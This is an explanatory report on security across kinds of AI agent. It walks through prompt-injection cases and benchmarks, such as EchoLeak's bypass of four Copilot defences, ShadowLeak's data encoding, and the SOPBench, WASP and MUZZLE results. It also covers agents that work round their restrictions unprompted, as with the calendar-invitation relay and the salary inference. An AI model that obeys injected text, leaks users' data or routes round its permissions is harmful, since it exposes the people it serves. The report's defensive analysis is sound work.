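# How security differs between kinds of AI agent

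## What kinds of AI agent are there, and what makes each open to attack?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools on a user's behalf. An ordinary chatbot answers a question about trains with text, but an agent using the same model can also look up the train, fill in the booking form and pay for the ticket. People want agents for this ability to act, but it also gives attackers more to gain. When NIST, the US standards institute, asked for comments on agent security, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, wrote in a letter that manipulating an agent produces a bad action rather than the bad answer a manipulated chatbot would give.

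The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The definition in Anthropic's letter requires only that the system decide what actions to take and then take them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* puts more weight on acting without human intervention. Six agencies from five countries wrote the guidance, and one of them, CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. Anthropic's looser definition seems more useful for security, because an agent that stops to ask permission still reads hostile web pages and still has access to the user's accounts.

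### The four layers of an agent

Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools, the harness and the execution environment. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest of three quotes in a folder. The model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open the folder itself. Instead, it writes a request in an agreed format that names a tool, such as one for reading files, and fills in the details. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text that the model receives, runs the requested tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is done. The execution environment is the machine, container or browser in which the work happens, together with its limits on files, processes and network connections.

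The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, has a slightly different list, with "system-level guardrails" roughly where Anthropic has the environment. More importantly, it distinguishes models and harnesses, which fail in probabilistic ways that are hard to predict, from the environment and the access to tools, which suit deterministic controls. For example, a classifier that looks for hostile text will catch some of it, while a network rule that forbids all outgoing connections works the same way every time, however persuasive the text is.

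Anthropic wrote that most security testing looks at the model, although the harness and the environment determine what an agent can do once something has gone wrong. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in making this argument, which moves part of the burden to whoever deploys them. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from several universities and from companies including Google and NVIDIA, goes further. It says designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforce security outside it.

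### Five kinds of agent

Anthropic's letter names five forms that agents now take.

- A code-running assistant is a chat assistant that executes code on the provider's servers and can connect to the user's accounts.
- A browsing agent reads and operates websites, often inside the user's logged-in browser.
- A local coding agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on a developer's own machine.
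- A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task and pass messages, files or results to one another.
- An SDK-built agent is one that an outside developer assembles from a software development kit (a package of ready-made code), with tools of the developer's choosing.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes the same five in nearly the same words. It cites Anthropic's letter, so their agreement is weak evidence that the division is right. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents by the environment they work in, into web agents, coding agents and "computer use" agents, which operate the graphical interface of any application on a machine. The five kinds overlap, since a developer can use a kit to build a browsing agent or a team of coding agents.

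The division does capture a difference in circumstances. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, describes two products that run code for the user. In the claude.ai chat product, the code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session and has no access to the user's own files. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, runs on the user's machine and has access to the filesystem, the command line and the network, which a coding agent needs to be useful. A hostile instruction that reaches Claude Code could therefore affect much more of the user's system than one that reaches the chat product, even if both products use the same model.

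### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The attack common to all five kinds is prompt injection, in which an agent follows an attacker's text as an instruction. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term, named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website might build a database query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so an attacker could type a fragment that the database executed as a command. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the visitor's text separately from the command so that the database never executes it.

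Language models have no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV against a job description. The model receives the instruction and the CV as one run of text, so a candidate who hides a line in the CV asking for approval may be approved. David C explains that the model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has no internal distinction between data and instructions. He concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

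Developers label which parts of the text came from the user, from a tool and from the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train the model to give these parts different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested what those labels do inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only from differences caused by the labels themselves.

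They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. That figure was 83% when the researchers removed the labels and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's. So the labels made almost no difference, and the style of the text determined who seemed to be speaking. In a separate experiment, style also affected behaviour. Forged reasoning that had steered models into harmful acts lost most of its effect when the researchers rephrased the same argument in a different style. The gardening conversation is a single case, but Ye and colleagues report that style outweighs labels in other models too.

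This is why labels and warnings help but don't solve the problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. It is unclear how far training can close the gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* only conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model, and some recent products resist known attacks very well. Still, a model that resists every attack in a test has only shown a low failure rate on those attacks, which is a weaker guarantee than a parameterised query provides.

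Prompt injection can be indirect or direct. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads during a task, such as a web page, a file or the output of a tool. The attacker needs no access to the agent, and the user typically never sees the text. In direct prompt injection, the hostile instructions arrive through the user's own input. Sometimes the user is the attacker and wants to override the developer's rules, but the user may also have been tricked. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the colleague pasted it into Claude Code. Defences that check whether an action matches the user's wishes are of little help in such cases, because the user entered the instruction.

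Writers use the term "prompt injection" differently. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) reserves it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and uses "jailbreaking" for directly tricking a model into saying something it should not. He worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's maker and not their problem.

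### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison's essay, injection can lead to theft when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

An email assistant has all three: it can read the user's private inbox, it receives text from anyone who knows the address, and it can send mail. An attacker can email the user instructions meant for the assistant, such as to forward any password-reset emails to the attacker's address and then delete them. If the model follows these instructions, the attacker can take over the user's other accounts, and the user may not notice. The Frontier Model Forum uses a similar case to show what happens when a designer limits each of the three.

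The first way to prevent the attack is to remove the untrusted content. If the assistant processes mail only from senders the user has approved, the attacker's message never reaches the model. This works only as long as the approved senders' accounts are secure, since an attacker who takes over a colleague's account can send messages to the model again. It also makes the assistant less useful, because much of the value of an email assistant lies in dealing with strangers.

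If the assistant instead reads mail from any sender but can access only one folder, such as delivery notices, a hostile message still reaches the model, which may well obey it. The assistant can't reach any password reset emails, but the attacker could still make it send a foolish message in the user's name.

The remaining option is to leave the inbox open but let the assistant send mail only to recipients on an approved list. An injection can still succeed and the model can still find the reset emails, but it cannot forward them to an attacker who is not on the list. This restriction only stops data from leaving, so the injection can still cause any other kind of damage, such as deleting emails.

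In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, on his weblog, Willison usually recommends removing the agent's ability to send data out, because this reduces the agent's usefulness least. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says injected text can still reach the model and distort an answer.

It is hard to find every way an agent can leak data. A request for a web page or an image can carry stolen data in its address. Willison's notes include a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox. Those emails could contain images from outside servers, and when the user opened one, the mail program requested the image and sent data to the attacker with the request.

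Each of the five kinds can hold all three parts of the trifecta, and each comes by them differently:

| Kind of agent | Where it runs | Whose authority it holds | What untrusted content it reads | How data can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-running assistant | The provider's servers, usually in a temporary container | The user's, for each account the user connects | Uploaded files, web pages, mail and documents from connected accounts | Web requests, links and images in replies, connected services that can send or share |
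| Browsing agent | A browser, often the user's own | The user's, on every site where the user is logged in | Any page it opens, including text that other visitors posted there | Web addresses it visits, forms it submits, messages it sends from the user's accounts |
| Local coding agent | The developer's machine | The developer's, including files and stored credentials | Code repositories, packages, documentation, tool output | Shell commands, network requests, code it uploads |
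| Multi-agent system | Wherever its member agents run | The user's, in whatever portion each agent passes on | Everything any member reads, plus the other members' messages | Any member with an outside connection |
| SDK-built agent | Wherever the developer deploys it | Whatever credentials the developer supplies, sometimes a whole organisation's | Depends on the tools: customer messages, records, web pages | Any tool that can write or send outside the system |

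The last two rows are vague because the designs they cover vary so much. Two agents built with an SDK may have less in common with each other than either has with a coding agent.

### Three sources of harm

Unlike prompt injection, much of what goes wrong with agents does not require an attacker. Anthropic's engineering account groups the risks by where they start. Users may direct an agent to do harm, either maliciously or by running a destructive command they do not understand. Outside attackers may attack it through the content it reads or through conventional flaws in the software around it. The agent may also act harmfully on its own, without being attacked or misused.

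This last source is the least familiar, and Anthropic's letter to NIST gives three examples. In the first, a user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either. In the second, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In the third, an agent without access to the personnel system works out salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information. In each case the agent stays within its permissions and pursues the goal it was given. The agent in the first example interprets the user's words reasonably. The second agent's workaround could be resourceful or alarming, depending on why it had no email access, which it may have no way of knowing.

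Anthropic argues that existing standards have no category for this. NIST's definition of a security incident requires events to be "without lawful authority", and here the user had granted the access. However, the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of responses to NIST's request for information, notes that the request mentioned harm from uncompromised models through misaligned objectives or "specification gaming", meeting the letter of a goal while missing its purpose. Better models may not remove the risk. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody had thought to write down.

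The three sources call for different kinds of detection. A filter can look for suspicious text in a web page, but an uncompromised agent that chooses a bad course of action has read nothing suspicious, and its credentials are valid. Limits on access work more evenly across the three, because an agent cannot leak a password that never enters the environment where it runs. But these limits stop only what somebody thought to rule out. The agent that inferred the salaries had permission to read every document it used. The unsolved problems listed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* include how to verify that a written policy captures what people intended.

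### One hidden instruction, two agents

Suppose a developer asks two agents that use the same model to explain how to install a software library. The library's instruction file contains a line, hidden from human readers, that tells any AI agent to find the developer's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Both agents read the file, and in both the model takes the line as an instruction.

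One agent runs in a tight sandbox, an environment that restricts the files, processes and network a program can reach. It has only a copy of the project folder. When the model requests the credentials file, the tool returns an error because the file isn't there. A request to the outside address also fails because the sandbox has no network connection. The attacker can still spoil the explanation or alter the copied code, and the altered code would matter if the developer later used it without checking it.

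The other agent can access everything in the developer's home directory and has an open network connection. When it requests the credentials file, it gets the credentials, and its next command sends them to the attacker. The attacker can then use them from another machine, so shutting down the agent no longer helps. The session record may contain only successful, authorised operations. Anthropic's letter compares a similar pair of agents and concludes that they fail in the same way but with different consequences.

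Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do if it were compromised or made a mistake. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows whenever someone gives an agent more access. People keep doing so because access makes agents useful.

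The standard way to limit the damage a compromised agent can do is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that answers questions about a database, for example, can have permission to read it but not to change it. Least privilege suits agents less well than ordinary programs. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its maker can list the permissions it needs when the user installs it. But an agent learns its task from a conversation, and the task may change halfway through. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting permissions when a step needs them and withdrawing them straight afterwards, but notes that an agent that updates a calendar from the inbox every morning would then have to ask for permission every morning.

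## What can go wrong when a chat assistant runs code and reads connected accounts?

A chat assistant runs code on the provider's servers rather than the user's machine, which limits the damage an attack can do. The potential damage grows when the user connects a mailbox or a cloud drive. In the best-known attacks on these assistants, researchers stole connected data without breaking out of any sandbox.

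### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has connected a mailbox and asks the assistant to chart what each supplier charged this year. The harness sends the model the question and a description of the available tools, and the model outputs a request to search the mailbox. A connector, a program that uses a permission the user granted earlier, runs the search at the mail provider. The harness then adds the matching messages to the model's input.

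The model then writes a short script to add up the figures and draw the chart. The harness runs the script in a container, a closed-off environment on the provider's servers, and passes the result back to the model. The model writes a reply, and the user's browser displays it along with any links and images.

The container limits only what the script can do. The mail search happens outside it, and so does the display of the reply.

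### What the container protects

In claude.ai, the script runs in a container built with gVisor, software that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and handles them itself. Anthropic says the container protects its infrastructure and keeps customers apart. Most of the security work before launch was therefore ordinary server security, such as configuring the network and setting up authentication between internal services. The reviewers concentrated on the parts Anthropic had written itself, because skilled attackers had been testing gVisor since long before agents existed.

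None of this protects the supplier's emails, because the model has already received them as text before the script runs. Any code in the container can also reach files that the user uploads. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* describes an attack on ChatGPT in which a hidden instruction gets the model to start a background program in the sandbox. The program waits for new documents and replaces the links in them with phishing links. The program stays in the sandbox, but the user downloads the altered documents.

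Confining an assistant to the container also prevents it from doing much of the work that people give to a local coding agent.

### EchoLeak: a leak through an image

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) explains how his team at the security company Aim found it. "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to open or click anything.

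The attacker sends the victim an email. Later, the victim asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with genuine documents. The email contains instructions for its reader to put the most sensitive information available into a web address. Copilot's reply then includes an image at that address. The victim's browser automatically tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

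Microsoft had defences against this, and the researchers had to get past four of them:

- A classifier looked for prompt injections in incoming mail. The researchers worded the email as if it were addressed to a human employee and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites from its replies, but it did not recognise a less common way of writing the same link.
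- The web page allowed images only from a list of approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and offered a service that fetches any address on request, so the researchers sent the data through it.
- Copilot normally cites the sources of its answers. The email told the reader never to refer to it, and Copilot left it out.

The attacker also needs Copilot to retrieve the email. The researchers wrote a long email with many sections, each presented as a guide to a different workplace topic, so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on many subjects.

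Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* says that Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, also records no attacks outside the research, but its source for this is Aim.

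Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation gets the model to use data from inside it. He wants defences built specifically against this, and Aim sells such defences. The description fits the case well. Each of the bypassed defences checked one feature of the attack, such as the wording of the email or the format of the link, and none stopped a stranger's email from directing what Copilot did with private files.

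### Approved domains that pass data on

Superhuman's email assistant shared the weakness in Microsoft's list of approved domains, as Willison describes in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. The assistant allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which stores data sent in a web address. A hostile email could therefore make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages to the attacker's form. Superhuman fixed the flaw.

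ChatGPT had a similar problem. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that its list of approved image domains covered a Microsoft storage service where anyone could open an account and read the access logs. According to Willison's summary in *The Summer of Johann*, an injection could use this to extract the user's chat history and saved memories.

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with network access in Cowork, its desktop assistant. A hostile file in the user's workspace contained instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude used the key to upload other files from the workspace to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was Anthropic's own service. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain lets the agent do everything the domain allows, including storing files in other people's accounts. It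 fixed this with a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credential.

### ShadowLeak: a leak from the provider's servers

EchoLeak depended on the victim's browser, which gave a company some chance of noticing the request or blocking it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research that did not involve the browser. Deep Research spends up to half an hour reading websites and, if the user allows it, connected accounts, and then writes a report. It opens web pages with its own tool, which runs on OpenAI's servers.

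Radware, a security company, sent a test mailbox an email containing instructions, which an attacker can hide with tiny or white text. When the user asked the agent to research the day's mail, it read the instructions, found an employee's name and address in another message, and opened a URL containing both.

The researchers needed several attempts to get this far. The agent refused plain requests to send personal data to an outside site, even when they presented the request as the user's own. When the email named the agent's tool for opening web pages and told it to retry after a failure, the agent sometimes opened the address but would not reliably put raw personal data in it. The researchers then told it to encode the data first, supposedly for security. The model did this before the request reached the tool, so any later check received only a meaningless string. Radware reports that this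 version worked every time in repeated tests, but does not give the number of tests.

The company's own web filters and monitoring could not have detected the leak, because the request went from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's. Radware also found no limit on which addresses the agent could open, whereas ChatGPT restricted the images it displayed. Radware argues that a shared document, a calendar invitation or a GitHub page could carry the same attack. This seems likely, since Deep Research reads all of these as text, but Radware demonstrated it only with Gmail.

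Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on 3 September.

### When hostile text becomes code

Both of those attacks used the assistant's ability to read and to make web requests. An attacker has another option when the assistant can also run code. Salt Labs, a security research group, tested this option in 2026 on Manus, a general-purpose agent connected to Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports the findings.

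Manus detected the first hidden prompt and warned the user, but Salt Labs noticed that it had begun to follow the instructions before a security mechanism stopped it. Salt Labs then tried disguising the prompt in several encodings and succeeded with a rare way of writing JavaScript that uses only a handful of different characters. When Manus tried to decode the text to read it, it executed the code on the server, and it warned the user only afterwards. The test showed that a stranger's email could cause code to run in the agent's environment. Because that code was a harmless statement, the test didn't show how much an attacker could have taken from there. Salt Labs reported the attack through Meta's bug bounty programme, and Manus is no longer vulnerable to it.

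*CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents of this type. The study tested six models in OpenInterpreter and OpenCodeInterpreter, two open-source programs that let a model write and run code. OpenInterpreter puts few restrictions on execution, while OpenCodeInterpreter has a more restrictive design. Each trial ran in a container with real system privileges. The benchmark then checked both the agent's reply and the state of the container, and classed the trial as safe, attempted or successful. A test that checked only the reply would count a trial as safe if the model wrote a refusal after the harmful code had already run.

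The benchmark has four kinds of attack. Direct injection places hostile instructions in the user's request, and indirect injection places them in the output of a tool. Memory poisoning inserts a false conversation history. The fourth attack adds a backdoor to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. A particular word in a later request triggers the backdoor.

Attacks that described the malicious code in words were the most successful, working in 62.5% of trials. Ordinary instructions succeeded in 55.6%, and actual code in 48.4%. Ba and colleagues conclude that the agents' defences respond to text that looks like dangerous code but miss the same content in prose. The agents also resisted openly malicious requests much better than requests whose harm was implicit. Attacks through tool output and conversation history worked better than direct injection. More capable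 models rejected some attacks by themselves, but they could also be more vulnerable to complex prompts because they followed instructions more faithfully.

These success rates probably overstate the danger to someone using a commercial assistant. For agents that run code automatically, the indirect attack replaced the model's code with the attacker's, so the trial tested what the environment permits and gave the model little chance to refuse. The backdoor attack assumes that the attacker can edit the developer's instructions, which a stranger sending an email normally cannot do. The results are more useful for comparing attacks than for estimating how often one would succeed against ChatGPT or Claude.

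### Hostile entries in saved memory

Files in a temporary container disappear when the session ends, but many assistants keep a memory. The harness saves notes about the user from one conversation and adds them to the model's input in later ones.

Suppose the assistant reads a hostile document in March and saves a note that the user's accountant has a new email address. In April, the user asks it to send some tax papers to the accountant. Nothing the assistant reads in April is hostile, and the request does come from the user. The note contains no instruction for a classifier to detect, only a false statement about the user. Deleting the March document would not help, because the note is stored separately.

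Anthropic compares this to the methods intruders use to keep access to a computer after breaking in. It expects the problem to grow as agents carry more information from one session to the next, and says classifiers will need to check that information when a session starts.

The memory attack in CIBER gives some idea of what a poisoned record can do. Ba and colleagues invented an earlier conversation in which a user asks for something malicious, the assistant does it and the user praises the result. They then made a new malicious request. The history encouraged the model to continue the pattern, and the request worked better with it than without it. OpenCodeInterpreter resisted the attack better because it isolates its processes.

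However, the researchers wrote the false history into the agent's memory themselves, so their results don't show how often an outsider could get a false entry saved. A whole invented conversation may also affect a model differently from a one-line note. Users can avoid the risk by turning memory off, but then they have to explain their circumstances again in every conversation.

### What the controls stop, and what they cost

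The simplest control is to give the assistant less access, though an assistant limited to one mail folder can't answer questions about the rest of the mailbox. A Menlo survey quoted by TechRadar found that 36% of consumers had given agents access to their email, 29% to cloud storage and 20% to financial accounts.

Read-only access stops the assistant from deleting or sending mail, but it does not always stop data from leaking. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak needed only to read the mail, because the data left by another route. In its advice to administrators, OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk, because the app can supply the data that an attacker wants. It rates writing as a high risk when administrators cannot rule out that an attacker would see the result. Administrators also have to consider what an app contains, because even safe connector software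 can deliver a hostile document.

Filtering the mail before the agent reads it takes little effort. Radware suggests removing invisible text and suspicious formatting, but considers this much less effective than monitoring whether the agent's actions still match the user's goal. Such filtering would probably have done little against EchoLeak, which relied on the wording of the email. Radware offers a product for protecting agents, so it has an interest in recommending more than a filter.

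Link checks address the leak itself. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the company stopped relying on a list of trusted sites because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI instead keeps an index of addresses that a crawler has found on the public web without access to anyone's conversations. The agent can automatically load any address in the index. For other addresses, either the agent has to find another source, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the link.

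An address made up to carry one user's secrets is very unlikely to be in the index. Encoding the data, as Radware did, makes no difference, because the check doesn't depend on recognising the data. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that the same mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, the route ShadowLeak used. In principle, an attacker could still learn something from which public pages an agent opens and in what order. The check also doesn't protect against false or hostile content on a page that the agent is allowed to open. For users, the main drawback is that new pages and private sharing links are likely to trigger warnings even when they are harmless.

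A provider can also cut off the container's network access. A script then can't send anything out, but it also can't download a dataset or install a missing package. Approving a few domains makes some downloads possible again, but one of those domains could pass data on.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode combines several of these restrictions. OpenAI introduced it for enterprise and similar plans in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and extended it to personal accounts in June. The mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It turns off Deep Research and agent mode, and stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web or downloading files for analysis. Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, cannot connect to the network. These limits would have blocked the routes that EchoLeak and ShadowLeak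 used.

With the mode on, search results may be old or missing, and the features that do the longest pieces of work are unavailable. OpenAI wrote in February that most users don't need the mode and that it is meant for people such as executives and security teams. But OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* acknowledges that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address the risks of some network features, especially the risk of prompt injection.

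Lockdown Mode also leaves some gaps. It does not change memory, so a false note can still carry over to the next session. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workplaces with managed accounts, connected apps stay available unless an administrator removes them, and OpenAI lists enabled apps among the remaining ways data could leak. Users of personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat, which is more convenient, but they have to judge which chats are safe.

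## Why are browsing agents hard to protect?

A chat assistant can do much of its work from stored copies of web pages, but a browsing agent has to use live websites, often while logged in as the user. It reads strangers' text before almost every action. It can also carry information from one website to another, something browser makers have tried for decades to stop websites from doing.

### Reading a page and acting on it

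Suppose a user asks a browsing agent to put the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in a shopping basket. The model receives the current page, as text or as a screenshot, and chooses one action, such as typing in the search box. It then receives the resulting page and chooses again. Researchers call this loop ReAct, short for reasoning and acting.

A shop's page may combine text from many people, including the seller's description, customer reviews, advertisements and the shop's own recommendations, as Piet, Chow and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026). The agent needs the reviews to choose well, so its developer can't simply hide them from the model. A hostile instruction in a review therefore reaches the model while it is deciding what to do next. The model could choose any action the browser allows, including leaving the shop and opening the user's mailbox.

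Rules are also harder to write for a browser than for most other tools. A developer can block a tool called "delete repository", but a browsing agent has general tools such as click, type and scroll. A click in the same spot might open a product, submit a purchase or delete an item, depending on the page.

Existing browser defences offer limited protection against harm by agents because they were designed for people. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026) note in *MUZZLE* that security warnings and CAPTCHAs rely on human judgement and limited attention. An agent can combine individually allowed actions to do harm without bypassing any of these defences.

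### How an agent carries data between websites

The same-origin policy is one of the main rules that keep websites apart. A page's origin consists of its protocol, host name and port number, so two different websites usually have different origins. The browser stops code on one page from reading a page with a different origin. If a user has a bank open in one tab and a hostile site in another, the hostile site can't read the account balance. The rule also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many pages do with advertisements.

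The same-origin policy restricts the code in web pages, but not the user, who can copy an account balance from one tab and paste it into another. A browsing agent can do the same. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that whatever the agent reads on one site stays in its interaction history, so it can later write that data into another.

For example, a user might ask the agent to check on a delivery in their email and then reply to a forum post. Someone has left a comment under the post telling AI assistants to include their user's home address in the reply. If the model follows the instruction, it types the address into the forum, and the browser treats this as ordinary typing.

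*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, treats each website, the agent's conversation, the model provider's servers and the wider internet as separate trust zones. The agent moves data between all of them, and data sent to the provider's servers is already outside the user's control.

### What seven browsers allow

In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested how seven products handle the boundary between websites (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). They built test pages on two domains and tried each agent by hand. They tested OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, with and without its agent mode.

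| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | No | Asks to switch to agent mode |
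| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four can both read another site's content and type it somewhere else, which is what an attacker needs to steal it. The researchers demonstrated the theft on Atlas in agent mode. In one version, the attacker's page displays another site in a frame. When the user asks for a summary, the agent follows instructions on the page to include the frame's contents and enter the summary into a form, which submits automatically.

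The attack also worked in the other direction, with a hostile frame stealing from the page around it. This version is more worrying. Sites that hold secrets usually prevent other sites from displaying them in a frame, which limits the first version, but many ordinary pages contain advertisements from other sites.

The researchers tested whether agents follow instructions on a page by asking them to do what the page said. Atlas in agent mode complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. Asking the agent to comply helps the attacker, so the study did not measure how often a real injection would succeed. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a complete injection attack. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined it.

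Even so, the study supports its main conclusion that the same-origin policy in these products is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, and Microsoft's Edge came out as one of the safer browsers, but the researchers also reported that Microsoft's Copilot was the only agent that freely read several tabs from different sites.

Information can leak between sites without an injection. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could draw on past conversations about other websites, so a false phone number from a page imitating the user's bank could reappear in a later conversation, much like a false note in a chat assistant's memory.

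### How often the data crosses

Wang and colleagues measured how often agents leak data in this way. Their benchmark, SOPBench, imitates ten kinds of private site, such as banks, mailboxes and pharmacies, and five places where people post or submit text. In each run, the agent does a task involving private information on one site, then a harmless task on another, where an attacker has planted instructions. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

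The researchers ran the open-source agents 100 times for each pair of sites, but ran Comet and Atlas, which they had to operate by hand, only three times per pair. Across the 50 pairs, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Three runs are too few to compare individual pairs, but the total is high enough to show that the problem extends beyond research prototypes.

How often data leaked depended heavily on the destination. BrowserOS, an open-source browser running GPT-5.4, leaked data to the imitation of Reddit in 3% to 42% of runs, depending on where the data came from. On Google Forms, it leaked data in 81% to 100% of runs. This may be because forms exist to collect information, so a request for more looks normal. When an automated attacker revised the instructions after each failure, the range on Reddit rose to 31%–73%.

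BrowserOS also leaked data in every run of a test without an attacker. A page displayed a private site in a frame, and the user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. Some users would say the agent had done what they asked. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and nobody had planted instructions.

### Hidden instructions: WASP and MUZZLE

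WASP, a benchmark that Evtimov and colleagues published in 2025, places hostile instructions in forum posts and in issues on GitLab, a site for sharing code. Its intermediate success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent starts to act on the instructions, and its end-to-end success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves the goal.

Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, ran 84 WASP attacks on agents with recent models. With only a browser, DeepSeek-V4-Flash started to follow the attacker's instructions in 46% of the GitLab cases and 50% of the forum cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none of the GitLab cases and 25% of the forum cases. None of these browser-only agents completed an attack. Only DeepSeek with access to both a browser and the sites' programming interfaces did, in 5.6% of the forum cases.

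The gap between the two measures is only partly reassuring, because the rates don't show why an agent starts an attack but fails to complete it. The agent may recognise the problem, or the attack may have too many steps for it. In the second case, a more capable agent would be more dangerous.

WASP's attacks are also fixed in advance, including the page, the position of the text and most of the wording. A determined attacker would watch what fails and try again. MUZZLE, built by Syros and colleagues at Northeastern University and Mozilla, automates this process. It runs the target agent on an ordinary task and records which parts of each page influence the agent. It then picks a promising place for an attack, such as a comment field, writes an instruction suited to the task, and tests it in a simulated web of connected applications. If the attack fails, MUZZLE analyses the record of what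 the agent did and tries different wording or another place.

MUZZLE found 44 attacks on four web applications, using ten attacker goals, three models and two agent designs. In three of the attacks, the harm crossed from one application to another. The total counts successful discoveries and doesn't measure how often an attack would work. The method assumes that the attacker can run a copy of the agent and watch its traffic with the model, which is realistic for a product that anyone can install. Launching the finished attack requires only the ability to post a comment or message.

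### Deception that would also fool a person

Some hostile pages contain no instructions to an AI. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to complete a customer survey, and the page offers entry into a prize draw in return for a bank card number. The agent enters the number. The same trick works on people, and Wu and colleagues call it AgentBait when the target is an agent.

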